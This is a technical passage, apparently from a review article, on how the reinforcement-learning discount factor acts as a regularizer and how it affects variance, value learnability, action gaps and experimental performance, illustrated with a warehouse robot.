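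[ (γ_eval − γ)/(1 − γ_eval) ] × (average of the lower-γ values under v)

to every state's value. For 0.99 and 0.9, the multiplier is 9. If two states are worth 8 and 12 at γ = 0.9 and v chooses between them equally, their average is 10, and the mixed environment makes them worth 98 and 102. The difference is still 4.

The theorem assumes a task that never ends because the proof relies on c being worth the same whatever the agent does. If episodes varied in length, a bonus at every step would favour policies that prolong the episode. We can treat the end of an episode as a state that the agent would otherwise never leave, but the mixing must also apply there and occasionally return the agent to the task.

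The theorem also requires the same weight ε for every state-action pair. With different weights, c would differ between actions and could change which action is best. The theorem covers only optimal policies, so two learners that stop before reaching the optimum may behave differently.

Arumugam and colleagues proposed another way to regularize a planner, which is to plan over policies that sometimes choose a random action. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez showed that, when rewards depend only on the state, this also amounts to mixing transition probabilities. But the distribution mixed in is the average of the transition distributions for the actions available in the current state, so it varies from state to state. The extra term is then larger in some states than in others, which can affect where the agent should go. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on a common distribution, so it no longer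 applies, and planning this way is not in general equivalent to lowering γ.

In some environments, every transition distribution already includes the same component with weight β. A classical result for undiscounted tasks shows that each round of value updates then shrinks errors to at most 1 − β times their previous size, as a discount factor of 1 − β would. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026) build on this result in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*. They measure errors by their span, the largest minus the smallest, so adding the same constant to every value makes no difference.

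Theorem 1 can be used in reverse on such an environment. If the robot has a 10 per cent chance of returning to its depot at every step, whatever it does, then planning with a discount factor of 0.99 gives the same policy as planning with 0.891 and no returns. The effective horizon for decisions is then about 9 steps, rather than the 100 implied by the discount factor alone.

### The prior implied by a lower discount factor

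Combining data with a prior, an assumption about the probabilities made before seeing the data, also mixes an estimated distribution with a fixed one. A Dirichlet prior, the standard choice for a set of probabilities, works like adding imaginary observations to the real ones. If 3 out of 10 recorded trips down an aisle ended in a particular state, a prior that adds one imaginary observation, spread evenly over 10 possible states, changes the estimate from 3/10 to 3.1/11, or about 28 per cent.

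With n real observations and A pseudo-observations, the prior has a weight of A/(n + A) in the combined estimate. Setting this equal to ε gives the size of the prior that matches a lower discount factor:

A = n (γ_eval − γ)/γ

When γ_eval is 0.99 and the training discount factor is 0.9, the prior contains one pseudo-observation for every 10 real ones. A state-action pair with 10 observations gets 1 pseudo-observation, and a pair with 1,000 gets 100. The table gives the matching regularizers for other training discount factors, with γ_eval kept at 0.99.

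| Training γ | Penalty λ in TD(0) | Reward scale in TD(0) | Mixing weight ε | Pseudo-observations per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.040 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.091 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 1.98 | 0.495 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 4.45 | 9.90 | 0.899 | 890 |

The number of pseudo-observations per real one is 2λ, so the same ratio sets the strength of regularization in both equivalences. At γ = 0, the ratio is infinite and the planner ignores the future, so the size of its data set no longer affects the weight it gives to its estimated transitions.

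A prior is most useful when there are few observations, because estimates are least reliable then, and its influence should fade as evidence accumulates. A prior that grows with the data keeps its influence. A fixed prior of 10 pseudo-observations would have a weight of 50 per cent after 10 real observations and 1 per cent after 1,000, whereas the prior implied by the lower discount factor has a weight of 9.1 per cent in both cases.

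Suppose a next state has a true probability of 50 per cent and the prior gives it 10 per cent. Giving the prior a weight of 9.1 per cent lowers the estimate by 3.6 percentage points on average. With 10 observations, the typical random error of the estimate without the prior is about 16 points, so the shift is comparatively small. With 1,000 observations, that random error is only about 1.6 points, so the shift does more harm than the error it was meant to reduce.

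Rathnam and colleagues calculate which weight on the prior minimizes the expected squared error of the transition estimates when the prior gives every state equal probability. This weight is K/(K + n), where n is the number of observations and K depends only on the true probabilities and the number of states, so the size of the best prior does not change with n. If a state-action pair leads to two of 10 states with equal probability, K is 1.25, and the best weight is about 11 per cent with 10 observations and 0.12 per cent with 1,000. Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 implies a weight of 9.1 per cent, which is close to the first figure but about 70 times the second. However, the weight that gives the most accurate transition probabilities does not always give the best policy, because some errors affect decisions more than others.

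The planner applies the same discount to every state-action pair, regardless of how much data there is for each. It therefore discounts a delayed payoff estimated from 1,000 trips just as heavily as one estimated from three. A prior could have the same effect only if it grew with the number of observations, and the planner makes no such adjustment. An engineer can raise γ as the whole data set grows, but the new value still applies to every pair.

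The implied prior also has the same distribution for every state and action, so it is a poor match for environments where different actions lead to very different places. If one action nearly always moves a robot left and the other nearly always moves it right, a sensible prior would treat them differently. The prior implied by a lower γ makes their outcomes look more alike, so the choice between them seems less important for the future.

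### Is a lower discount factor pessimistic?

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the same kind of mixture differently. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded data and cannot collect more to test its conclusions. Many offline methods are therefore pessimistic. They consider a range of models consistent with the data and choose the policy with the best worst-case result across them.

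Hu and colleagues consider every model that mixes the original transition probabilities (weight 1 − ε) with some distribution common to all states and actions (weight ε). Their Lemma 3.4 shows that planning at (1 − ε)γ_eval is equivalent, up to a constant in the values, to choosing the policy with the best worst case over these models. The policies match because, by Theorem 1 of Rathnam and colleagues, the policy that is optimal at the lower γ is optimal in every one of these models, so no other policy can have a better worst case.

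The same argument makes "pessimism" a debatable description. A planner that judged each policy by its best case over the set would choose the same policy, because that policy is also optimal in the most favourable model. The set includes only models that are wrong in the same way for every action, so it excludes, for example, a model where one rarely tried action is much worse than it looks. Offline methods usually try to guard against that kind of error.

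The interpretation still leads to a useful guarantee. Hu and colleagues bound the loss of an offline planner whose only protection against errors is a lower γ, provided the data cover the situations the best policy would encounter. As the number of samples N grows, ε shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the training discount factor approaches γ_eval. The adjustment again applies to the data set as a whole, not to each state-action pair.

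### Equivalence without a model

Algorithms such as Q-learning estimate action values directly and have no transition probabilities to mix. Theorem 2 of Rathnam and colleagues covers this case by changing the value of the next state. Instead of the highest action value there, V(s′), the learner uses

(1 − ε) V(s′) + ε Q_reg

where Q_reg is the same constant for every state and action. A learner that does this at γ_eval has the same optimal policy as an ordinary learner at (1 − ε)γ_eval. The proof is the one used for Theorem 1, because the constant contributes γ_eval ε Q_reg to every action's value and cannot change which is best.

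The regularizer pulls the values of next states closer together. Suppose two actions lead to states worth 98 and 102, and Q_reg is 100. With ε = 0.0909, the learner uses about 98.2 and 101.8 instead, so the gap shrinks from 4 to about 3.64. Discounting by 0.99 then reduces the gap to 3.6, the same as discounting the original gap of 4 by 0.9. The future therefore counts for less in the choice between the two actions, while any difference in their immediate rewards still counts in full.

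Theorem 2 resembles Amit and colleagues' result in that both shrink value estimates, but theirs shrinks them towards zero, whereas Theorem 2 shrinks them towards Q_reg, which can be any number. When the values are stored in a table, the choice of Q_reg doesn't affect the best policy. But a neural network has limited capacity and training time, so values around 100 may be harder for it to learn than values around zero, even if the values differ from one another by the same amounts.

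Rathnam and colleagues also connect discounting to the λ-return, a common way of combining recorded rewards with estimated values. A k-step return adds up k recorded rewards and then uses an estimate for everything after them. The λ-return is a weighted average of these returns for all k, with geometrically declining weights. To keep its parameter separate from the penalty λ, call it κ. The weight on the k-step return is then (1 − κ)κ^(k−1). If R₁, R₂, … are the recorded rewards and V₁, V₂, … are the values of the states that follow them, collecting terms gives

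λ-return = Σ (γ_eval κ)^k R_(k+1) + (1 − κ) γ_eval Σ (γ_eval κ)^k V_(k+1)

where both sums start at k = 0. Setting κ = γ/γ_eval turns the first sum into the ordinary return at the lower discount factor γ. Training with a lower γ therefore amounts to using a λ-return and replacing every estimated future value with zero.

If the values are accurate, the full λ-return is correct on average, so the second sum is exactly what a lower γ leaves out. The bias of the lower-γ value, compared with the value at γ_eval, is

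bias = −(γ_eval − γ) E[ V₁ + γV₂ + γ²V₃ + … ]

where each V is the policy's true value at γ_eval. The robot that earns 1 at every step has a value of 100 at 0.99. The discounted rewards at 0.9 account for 10 of this, and the bias is −90. It is hard to call that a close approximation to a λ-return.

For choosing actions, however, the total bias matters less than how it varies across actions. If the bias were the same for every action, the best action would not change. The bias is largest for actions that soon lead to valuable states, which are the states a delayed-payoff strategy is meant to reach. A λ-return with accurate values would still credit recharging for the deliveries that follow, while the truncated return gives it only part of that credit.

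### Same parameters or same policy

The two main equivalences therefore match different things. In Amit and colleagues' result, a run with a lower γ and a run with the penalty and scaled rewards have the same parameters after every update, so their estimates share any errors caused by scarce data. An agent that derives its actions from these estimates acts identically in both runs, given the same random draws.

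The first theorem of Rathnam and colleagues shows that a planner with a lower discount factor and one with an explicit regularizer can have the same optimal policy. Their values may still differ by a constant. States worth 8 and 12 to one planner may be worth 98 and 102 to the other, so an experimenter who compared only these values could wrongly conclude that the planners had learned different things. Comparing the differences between action values would avoid this mistake, since the constant cancels. The planners would act identically, provided that both had found the optimum and no two actions were tied.

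## How does the discount factor change variance and the difficulty of learning values?

A lower discount factor makes returns less noisy, because it reduces the weight of random variation in late rewards. Suppose that the reward at every step includes independent noise with variance σ² and that the task never ends. The noise k steps ahead enters the return multiplied by γᵏ, so its variance is multiplied by γ²ᵏ. The variance of the return is then

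σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − γ²)

If rewards are independent and each has variance σ², the discounted return over an infinite horizon has variance σ²/(1 − γ²). This is 50.3σ² at γ = 0.99 and 5.3σ² at γ = 0.9, so a learner needs about 9.5 times as many runs at 0.99 to estimate the average return with the same precision.

The ratio depends on both assumptions. If episodes last only 20 steps, it falls to about 3.2, because fewer late rewards add noise. If rewards are positively correlated over time, it rises, to about 17 when rewards one step apart have a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation declines geometrically with distance.

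### When is a delayed payoff easiest to detect?

Lowering γ also shrinks the payoff that the learner is trying to detect. If an action brings a payoff b after k steps, the payoff adds γᵏb to the return, and the standard deviation of the noise is σ/√(1 − γ²). The signal-to-noise ratio is

(b/σ) · γᵏ √(1 − γ²)

The ratio peaks at γ² = k/(k + 1), where its derivative is zero. The number of rollouts (runs starting from the decision) needed to detect the payoff is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio.

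| Delay k | γ at which the payoff is easiest to detect | Rollouts needed at 0.99 for each one at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.913 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.976 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.990 | 0.0007 |

Payoffs up to 11 steps away are easier to detect with a discount factor of 0.9 than with 0.99, but later payoffs are harder to detect. For a payoff 20 steps away, a learner using 0.9 needs about 4.7 times as many rollouts to detect it as one using 0.99.

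Discounting reduces the later gains from a delayed-reward strategy but not the reward it gives up immediately. The warehouse robot's recharging stop loses one delivery now and brings two extra deliveries 10 steps later. Suppose σ is one delivery and the robot tries both options equally often until the expected difference in average return is twice its standard error. This takes about 615 rollouts per option at γ = 0.99 and about 500 at 0.98, but about 2,100 at 0.95, where the later deliveries barely outweigh the lost one. At 0.9, recharging is no longer worthwhile, so more data would only strengthen the evidence against it.

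If the two extra deliveries came after 2 steps instead of 10, recharging would be worthwhile at discount factors of both 0.9 and 0.99. The robot would need about 110 rollouts per option at 0.9 and about 440 at 0.99. With a limited number of rollouts, the myopic robot could therefore learn to recharge when the far-sighted one does not.

These figures are illustrative and assume independent noise of constant size, a task that never ends, a fixed policy after the decision, and a learner that compares complete recorded returns. A learner with a good value function can remove much of the noise, which would change the number of rollouts and possibly the ranking of the discount factors.

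### Discounting as variance control

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They run it, then make actions more likely if the results were better than expected and less likely if they were worse. The size of each adjustment depends on an estimate of the action's advantage, which is its value minus the policy's average value in that state. Noisy returns make the adjustments noisy, so these methods often use a γ below 1 to reduce this noise, even when the objective has no discounting.

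In *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, Baxter and Bartlett (2001) analysed how discounting affects an algorithm that maximizes the long-run average reward. The algorithm credits each reward to all earlier actions, but multiplies the credit by a constant factor, equivalent to γ, for every step since the action. They showed that the estimated direction of improvement is close to the true one if the effective horizon exceeds the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect which states are likely. Raising the factor towards 1 reduces the bias further but increases the variance.

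*Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, 2001) notes that even a low discount factor causes little bias in an environment that mixes quickly. Slow mixing makes the consequences of actions last longer, which favors a longer horizon, but it also means that a short run covers less of the environment, which makes estimates noisier and favors a shorter one. When Amit and colleagues estimated the values of a fixed policy from two runs of 50 steps, lowering γ helped more when mixing was slow.

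Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe the bias through a response function. For each delay l, it gives the change in expected reward l steps later that results from taking a particular action instead of following the policy's usual mix:

χ(l) = E[reward l steps later | state, action] − E[reward l steps later | state]

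The advantage is the sum of γˡχ(l) over all delays. If the robot currently recharges half the time, recharging has a response of −0.5 at delay 0, +1 at delay 10 and zero at every other delay. Rewards at those other delays add only noise to the estimate. Discounting reduces this noise but also reduces the weight on the response at delay 10. Discounting causes little bias only if an action's effects on reward fade within the effective horizon.

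Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to maximize total undiscounted reward. Intermediate discount factors worked best, from 0.96 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and from 0.99 to 0.995 for walking on two legs. Each time step in the walking task lasted 0.01 seconds, so the best effective horizons were one to two seconds, in episodes of up to 20 seconds. A lower γ helped by making learning easier, even though the task did not reward short-term behaviour.

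Their method has a second way of reducing noise, the parameter of the λ-return, which we again call κ. It estimates the advantage as

Σ (γκ)ˡ δₗ

where δₗ is the gap between the old and better informed value estimates in a TD update l steps later. If the value function is accurate, lowering κ reduces noise without adding bias. If the value function is zero everywhere, as it may roughly be at the start of training, δₗ is just the reward, and κ acts as additional discounting. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, a delivery 10 steps away then has a weight of 0.54 instead of 0.90. A policy trained at 0.99 may therefore be more myopic early in training than its discount factor suggests.

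### Discounting the critic but not the actor

Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, with the help of a learned value function, the critic. In theory, maximizing the discounted return from the start of an episode requires the critic to discount future rewards and the actor to weight its update at step t by γᵗ. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that most implementations leave out the actor's weight.

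With this weight, γ would also determine how much the policy learns from different parts of an episode. An update at step 50 would have a weight of 0.61 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.005 at γ = 0.9. A myopic twin could behave poorly late in an episode because it had learned almost nothing from late steps, even if the best action there gave an immediate reward. Without the weight, both twins learn equally from early and late steps, but the update no longer exactly follows the discounted objective.

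Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions on 12 combinations of a simulated robot and a discount factor, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. The version without the actor's weight did better in 8 of them, even when they scored policies by discounted return. They attribute this to features the network learned from later steps.

They also built environments where the sign of the reward flips once γᵗ falls below 0.05, so that an agent learns the wrong behaviour for early steps from late ones. In these environments, the version without the weight did much worse in 10 of the 12 combinations. Whether a low-γ twin benefits from late experience thus depends on how closely that experience resembles early experience.

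### Are long-horizon values harder to learn?

At γ = 0, learning values only requires predicting immediate rewards, so some training methods start with a short horizon and lengthen it. *HJB Optimal Feedback Control with Deep Differential Value Functions and Action Constraints* (2019) does this for continuous control. The learner starts with a horizon so short that the value is zero everywhere, then follows the solution as the horizon grows.

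One measure of difficulty is the condition number of the equations that define the values. For a fixed policy with rewards r and transition matrix P, these equations are

(I − γP)V = r

The condition number of I − γP limits how much a relative error in r can grow when we solve for V. If we measure vectors by their largest absolute entry, I − γP can stretch a vector by at most 1 + γ, and its inverse can stretch one by at most 1/(1 − γ). The condition number is therefore at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 199 at γ = 0.99 and 19 at γ = 0.9.

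An error that raises every reward by the same amount grows by the full factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the value estimates, but it doesn't change which action looks best. If the environment mixes well, errors in the differences between states' values grow much less.

Suppose a warehouse has a busy state, in which the robot earns 1 per step, and a quiet state, in which it earns nothing. At each step, the warehouse switches states with probability p. The values of the two states average 0.5/(1 − γ) and differ by 1/(1 − γ(1 − 2p)).

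| Chance of switching p | γ | Average value | Difference between busy and quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 5 | 1.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 50 | 1.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 50 | 33.6 |

With fast switching, raising γ makes the average value 10 times as large but increases the difference between the states by only 9 per cent. The full values become harder to predict accurately enough to tell the states apart, since an error of 2 per cent on a value of 50 is half the difference between them. Learning only the difference is hardly any harder than before. With slow switching, raising γ roughly quadruples the difference.

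The same distinction applies to the result in *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems* (Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen, 2018). The paper considers every value function that could be optimal in some environment with rewards between 0 and Rmax. This set contains every assignment of values between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ). To produce any such assignment, the paper constructs an environment where the agent stays in each state forever and receives 1 − γ times that state's assigned value at every step.

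The Rademacher complexity of the set is Rmax/(2(1 − γ)), or 50Rmax at γ = 0.99 and 5Rmax at 0.9. It does not depend on the number of states. The complexity grows with γ only because the range of values grows. If we multiply the values by 1 − γ, they lie between 0 and Rmax at every discount factor, and the complexity is always Rmax/2. Doubling all rewards would double the complexity without making any decision harder or changing the number of policies that could be optimal.

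An inequality in the same paper limits how much values can differ between states. If the agent can travel between any two states in at most D steps on average, the lowest value under the best policy is at least γᴰ times the highest. For D = 10, the values can differ by at most 6.5Rmax at γ = 0.9 and 9.6Rmax at γ = 0.99. The highest possible value increases much more, from 10Rmax to 100Rmax.

### Action gaps

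A learner can estimate values imprecisely and still choose well, provided its errors are smaller than the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. Suppose that the robot is in a corridor with a single reward of 1, which ends the task. The reward arrives k steps later if the robot moves towards it, and k + 2 steps later if it first takes a step in the wrong direction. The action gap is

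γᵏ − γᵏ⁺² = γᵏ(1 − γ²)

| γ | Gap at k = 0 | Gap at k = 10 | Gap at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0007 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.066 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |

At a high γ, the gaps are all small because a two-step delay barely reduces the discounted return. At a low γ, the gaps are large near the reward but tiny far away. The best policy is the same in every row, but the kind of accuracy a learner needs to find it depends on γ.

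Lehnert and colleagues proved that the gaps between action values can shrink to zero as γ approaches 1. If the agent can travel between any two states in at most D steps on average, the values of the best and worst actions in any state differ by at most (1 − γᴰ⁺¹) times the highest value. This difference must shrink to zero if the highest value stays bounded, as it does in the corridor. If rewards continue forever, the highest value can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). The bound then approaches (D + 1)Rmax, so the gaps need not shrink to zero.

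*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) objects that the collapse occurs only if all rewards are transient, and that such tasks suit undiscounted learning over episodes of limited length. Value estimates can then be as large as the maximum reward times the episode length, regardless of γ. In the corridor, though, the robot would have no reason to hurry without a discount unless it was close to running out of time.

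In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) tested whether low discount factors cause trouble simply because they make some gaps so small. They used a chain of 50 states with a reward at the left end and a penalty at the right, so moving left was always best, whatever the discount factor. The learner represented values with features that each covered 1, 2, 3 or 5 neighbouring states and could, in principle, represent the correct values exactly. They updated every state and action in turn, so differences in exploration could not affect the result.

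The learner did well at all discount factors when there was one feature per state. With wider features, performance fell sharply once γ dropped below a threshold, which rose with feature width. Below that threshold, the learner failed to find a policy that was optimal by its own objective. An experimenter who saw only its behaviour could mistake this failure for a preference for early reward.

Multiplying all rewards by 100, and therefore the gaps too, did not lower the threshold. We should expect this from a linear learner that starts from zero, because all its estimates grow by the same factor and keep their order. Adding 100 to every action value, which makes the gaps smaller relative to the values, made no significant difference either.

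Van Seijen and colleagues instead blame differences in gap size between states. In our corridor, the gap at k = 0 is 194 times the gap at k = 50 for γ = 0.9, but only 1.7 times for γ = 0.99. A learner that minimizes average squared error may spread its errors fairly evenly across states. An error of 0.01 does not change the choice when the gap is 0.19, but can reverse it when the gap is 0.001.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed Q-learning to store values on a logarithmic scale, which makes the gaps more similar in size. This method has the same optimal policy, and it worked at low discount factors on the chain even with wide features. They also applied it to DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and tuned both algorithms on six Atari games. The best γ was 0.99 for the original and 0.96 for the logarithmic version. Discount factors of 0.1 and 0.5 still did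 worse, so uneven gaps may not be the only problem. The researchers suspect that other settings also hurt performance, because they had left them at values suited to a high γ.

### Separating noise from the difficulty of the values

Noise also makes values harder to learn, so comparing learners at different discount factors does not show whether the values themselves are harder to represent. Lehnert and colleagues removed the noise by training neural networks to predict exact optimal values. For each discount factor, they calculated these values for all 1,386,375 states of a task in which an agent collects fruit on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent then always moved to the neighbouring cell with the highest predicted value.

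Both very low and very high discount factors led to poor performance. The smaller network, with 50 hidden units, deteriorated quickly from about γ = 0.8, while a larger one did well over a much wider range. With the exact values, however, performance kept improving above γ = 0.7, so the decline at high γ must have come from the networks' approximation errors. More complex values could explain this decline, but so could the gaps between action values, which shrink at high γ in this task because it ends when the fruit runs out. Longer training and other learning rates made no significant difference.

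Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in PPO. They trained simulated robots to maximize total undiscounted reward over at most 1,000 steps, with critic discount factors of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. They tuned the learning rate for each configuration and averaged the results over 30 runs. The best discount factor was always below 1.

The standard critic in these experiments learned from complete recorded returns, which are especially noisy at γ = 1. To reduce this noise, the researchers trained another critic on one reward plus the estimated value of the next state. This helped at γ = 1 in four tasks, but a γ below 1 was still better. They then reduced the noise further by averaging over extra actions tried from the same state. This worked roughly as expected at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 it made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks. The extra actions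 led to states the critic had not trained on, which suggests that the critic generalized less well at γ = 1.

Their next experiment fixed γ at 1 and varied the maximum number of rewards counted. The critic had a separate output for each horizon, and all outputs used the same learned features. When the critic had outputs only up to the chosen horizon, the best horizon was usually shorter than the full episode. When it always learned all horizons up to 1,024 steps, using the longest was almost always among the best choices. Zhang and colleagues concluded that shorter horizons help because the network can learn simpler features, an advantage it loses if it has to learn features for long horizons anyway. But long-horizon targets can also be noisier, and that noise would affect the shared features too, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of simpler features from that of less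 noise.

A noise-free calculation gives some further support. For a simulated chain of 100 states, the researchers generated 30 random features per state and found the weighted combination that best matched the exact values. On average, the error rose with γ even when divided by the size of the values, so scale does not explain the increase. However, the features did not include a constant, which most networks have in their final layer and could use to fit the part of the value that is the same in all states. The researchers do not claim that values always become harder to represent as γ rises.

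### Return scale and fixed coefficients

Schulman and colleagues note that γ largely determines the scale of the value function. This matters when training combines returns with another term whose strength is fixed. A common example is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random so that it continues to explore. With a coefficient τ, the best policy in a single decision chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). For two actions with an action gap Δ, the better one has probability

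1/(1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

Suppose the robot chooses once between an aisle where it earns 1 per step and one where it earns 0.9, then stays there. The first aisle is better from the first step, so choosing it doesn't depend on a delayed payoff. The aisles' values differ by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 1 at γ = 0.9. If τ is 1, the far-sighted robot chooses the better aisle more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and the myopic robot only 73 per cent of the time. If τ were reduced to 0.1, the myopic robot would choose as reliably as the far-sighted robot did at τ = 1.

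A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has a similar effect. This divergence measures how far a policy's action probabilities have moved from a reference policy's, such as those of the policy before training. If the reference robot chooses the better aisle 10 per cent of the time and the coefficient is again 1, training at 0.99 still raises this above 99.9 per cent, but training at 0.9 raises it only to 23 per cent. A twin can therefore lack a behaviour because the penalty kept it closer to its starting point.

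Some algorithms add the bonus to the reward at every step and discount the total. If a policy earns 1 per step and receives a bonus of 0.1 per step, the discounted totals are 100 and 10 at γ = 0.99, and 10 and 1 at γ = 0.9. The ratio stays the same, whereas a bonus outside the return would count for more as the return shrank. But this does not correct the one-off choice between aisles, because the robot receives the bonus for randomizing that choice only once, while the difference in earnings continues. The probabilities are still more than 99.9 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 73 per cent at γ = 0.9.

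Many implementations also normalize advantages by subtracting each batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This cancels any factor that multiplies all advantages equally, but γ shrinks later payoffs more than earlier ones. If reward noise accounts for most of the standard deviation, the normalized size of a payoff k steps away is proportional to γᵏ√(1 − γ²), the same expression that determines how easy the payoff is to detect. For a payoff equal to σ that is 10 steps away, the normalized size is 0.15 at γ = 0.9 and 0.13 at γ = 0.99. At 20 steps, it is 0.05 and 0.12. With the same entropy coefficient, the entropy bonus would therefore weigh slightly less against the 10-step payoff in the myopic twin than in the far-sighted one, but more than twice as much against the 20-step payoff.

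The scale of the values can also affect the policy if the actor and critic share layers. When values are 10 times as large, the critic's squared error can be 100 times as large, so a fixed coefficient on that error gives the critic more influence over the shared layers in the far-sighted agent. Zhang and colleagues used separate networks for the actor and critic, so their experiments don't have this problem.

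## How large are these effects in experiments, and when do they reverse?

In experiments, lowering the discount factor improves long-term results most when data are scarce. The size of the gain also depends on how the data are spread across states, what else the algorithm does to avoid overfitting, and how far away the important rewards are. When the largest reward takes many steps to reach, a lower discount factor can make an agent more sensitive to errors in its model and cause it to forgo that reward.

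### Small and large data sets

Amit and colleagues ran their first experiments on 4-by-4 grids. One randomly chosen goal state had an average reward of 1, and every other state had an average reward drawn at random between −0.5 and 0.5. The agent could stay put or try to move in four directions, and the probability that a move succeeded varied from state to state. Each result is an average over 1,000 random grids.

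The researchers first used 50-step runs to estimate the values of a policy that chose actions at random. With few runs, a lower training discount factor brought TD(0)'s estimates significantly closer to the true values at γ_eval = 0.99. The reduction in noise must have been large to outweigh the added bias, since the average true value in these grids falls from about 6.25 at a discount factor of 0.99 to about 0.625 at 0.9. The same pattern held when they scored only the ranking of the states, which matters more for choosing actions.

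Without regularization, least-squares TD had larger errors than TD(0), and regularization helped it at every data size. This may be partly because TD(0) was already regularized in effect, since it started from zero and made only 5,000 updates with a shrinking learning rate. If the data cover the 16 states evenly, a rough calculation puts the average estimate after those updates about 57 per cent below the level it would eventually reach at γ = 0.99, but less than 1 per cent below it at γ = 0.9. Stopping early therefore kept the far-sighted learner's estimates small, much as an explicit penalty would.

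Amit and colleagues also tested whether better value estimates led to better policies. In each of five rounds, the agent collected runs of 10 steps, estimated action values with SARSA, and switched to the actions with the highest estimates, apart from occasional random choices. Lowering γ and adding an L2 penalty brought similar gains, and smaller data sets needed stronger regularization of either kind.

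In the second half of their paper, the researchers trained neural networks to control simulated robots. They used TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, and limited training to at most 200,000 steps. They tried discount factors from 0.1 to 1 and scored the final policies by their total undiscounted reward in new episodes. With 200,000 steps, values around 0.99 worked best. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better, such as 0.8 in a task with a four-legged robot, which gives an effective horizon of only 5 steps.

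The gains varied widely from task to task, so Amit and colleagues recommend searching for the best γ separately for each environment and amount of data. Unlike the learner in the first gridworld tests, the robots collected their own training data, so a robot trained at γ = 0.8 would have visited different states from one trained at 0.99. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from fitting the data less closely and how much from collecting more useful data.

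If the best γ rises with the amount of data, an engineer can raise γ during training. Prokhorov and Wunsch described such a schedule in 1997, and OpenAI used a similar one in 2018 for OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. A policy trained this way has no single discount factor, so the final γ alone does not describe how far-sighted its training was.

### Unevenly collected data

Amit and colleagues tested the effect of uneven data by drawing 400 samples from distributions at different distances from uniform and estimating values with least-squares TD. Lowering γ helped most when the samples covered the states evenly. The researchers had predicted this because the penalty from lowering γ is weaker on rarely visited states.

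However, an ordinary L2 penalty lost effectiveness in the same way, even though it applies equally to every state, so the predicted mechanism cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that uneven samples leave some states with almost no data, and shrinking an estimate cannot make up for that.

To study uneven data in certainty-equivalence planning, Rathnam and colleagues compared a lower γ with a uniform prior that adds the same number of pseudo-observations to every state-action pair. When every pair had the same amount of real data, the two methods had identical losses, as the paper's theorem predicts. They then chose starting states and actions at random, so the counts could differ, and averaged the results over 5,000 data sets.

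This mild unevenness was enough to give the uniform prior a significantly lower loss than discount regularization in the 10-state random environments that Jiang and colleagues had used and in a task called River Swim. In a gridworld, the two performed similarly.

If we spread 200 samples at random over 20 state-action pairs, the pair with the fewest typically has about 5 and the pair with the most about 16. The prior implied by a lower γ is about three times as large for the pair with the most samples as for the pair with the fewest, whereas a uniform prior is the same size for both.

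The researchers also used a brain tumour simulator, based on patient data, in which the agent decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. The reward is the reduction in tumour size minus a penalty for treatment. Discount regularization and the uniform prior performed about equally well here, but choosing the wrong strength for either could greatly increase the loss. Overall, uneven data clearly disadvantaged discount regularization in two of the four environments.

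Rathnam and colleagues' method calculates a separate regularization strength for each state-action pair from its number of observations and estimated transition probabilities. In the tumour simulator, the method needed no tuning, and its loss was close to the lowest either of the other methods achieved. It also matched or came close to the best uniform prior in the other three environments. Discount regularization can therefore reduce performance even when an engineer has found the best single value of γ.

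### Coverage of the best policy

A learner does not always need data that cover all states evenly. Suppose an expert operator drives the warehouse robot and almost always takes the best route. The recorded data are very uneven, but they contain a lot of information about the best policy. If the operator instead drives at random, the data may be more even but contain little about the later parts of that route.

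Hu and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, c. In a tabular problem, c is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If the best policy spends 20 per cent of its time on a pair that makes up 1 per cent of the data, c is at least 20. The coefficient is usually low for expert data and may be high for random data.

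Their bound for an offline learner that already penalizes uncertain estimates shows how coverage and data size affect the choice of γ. Let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon during training and h_eval the effective horizon for evaluation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound has the form

loss ≤ A h² + (h_eval − h)

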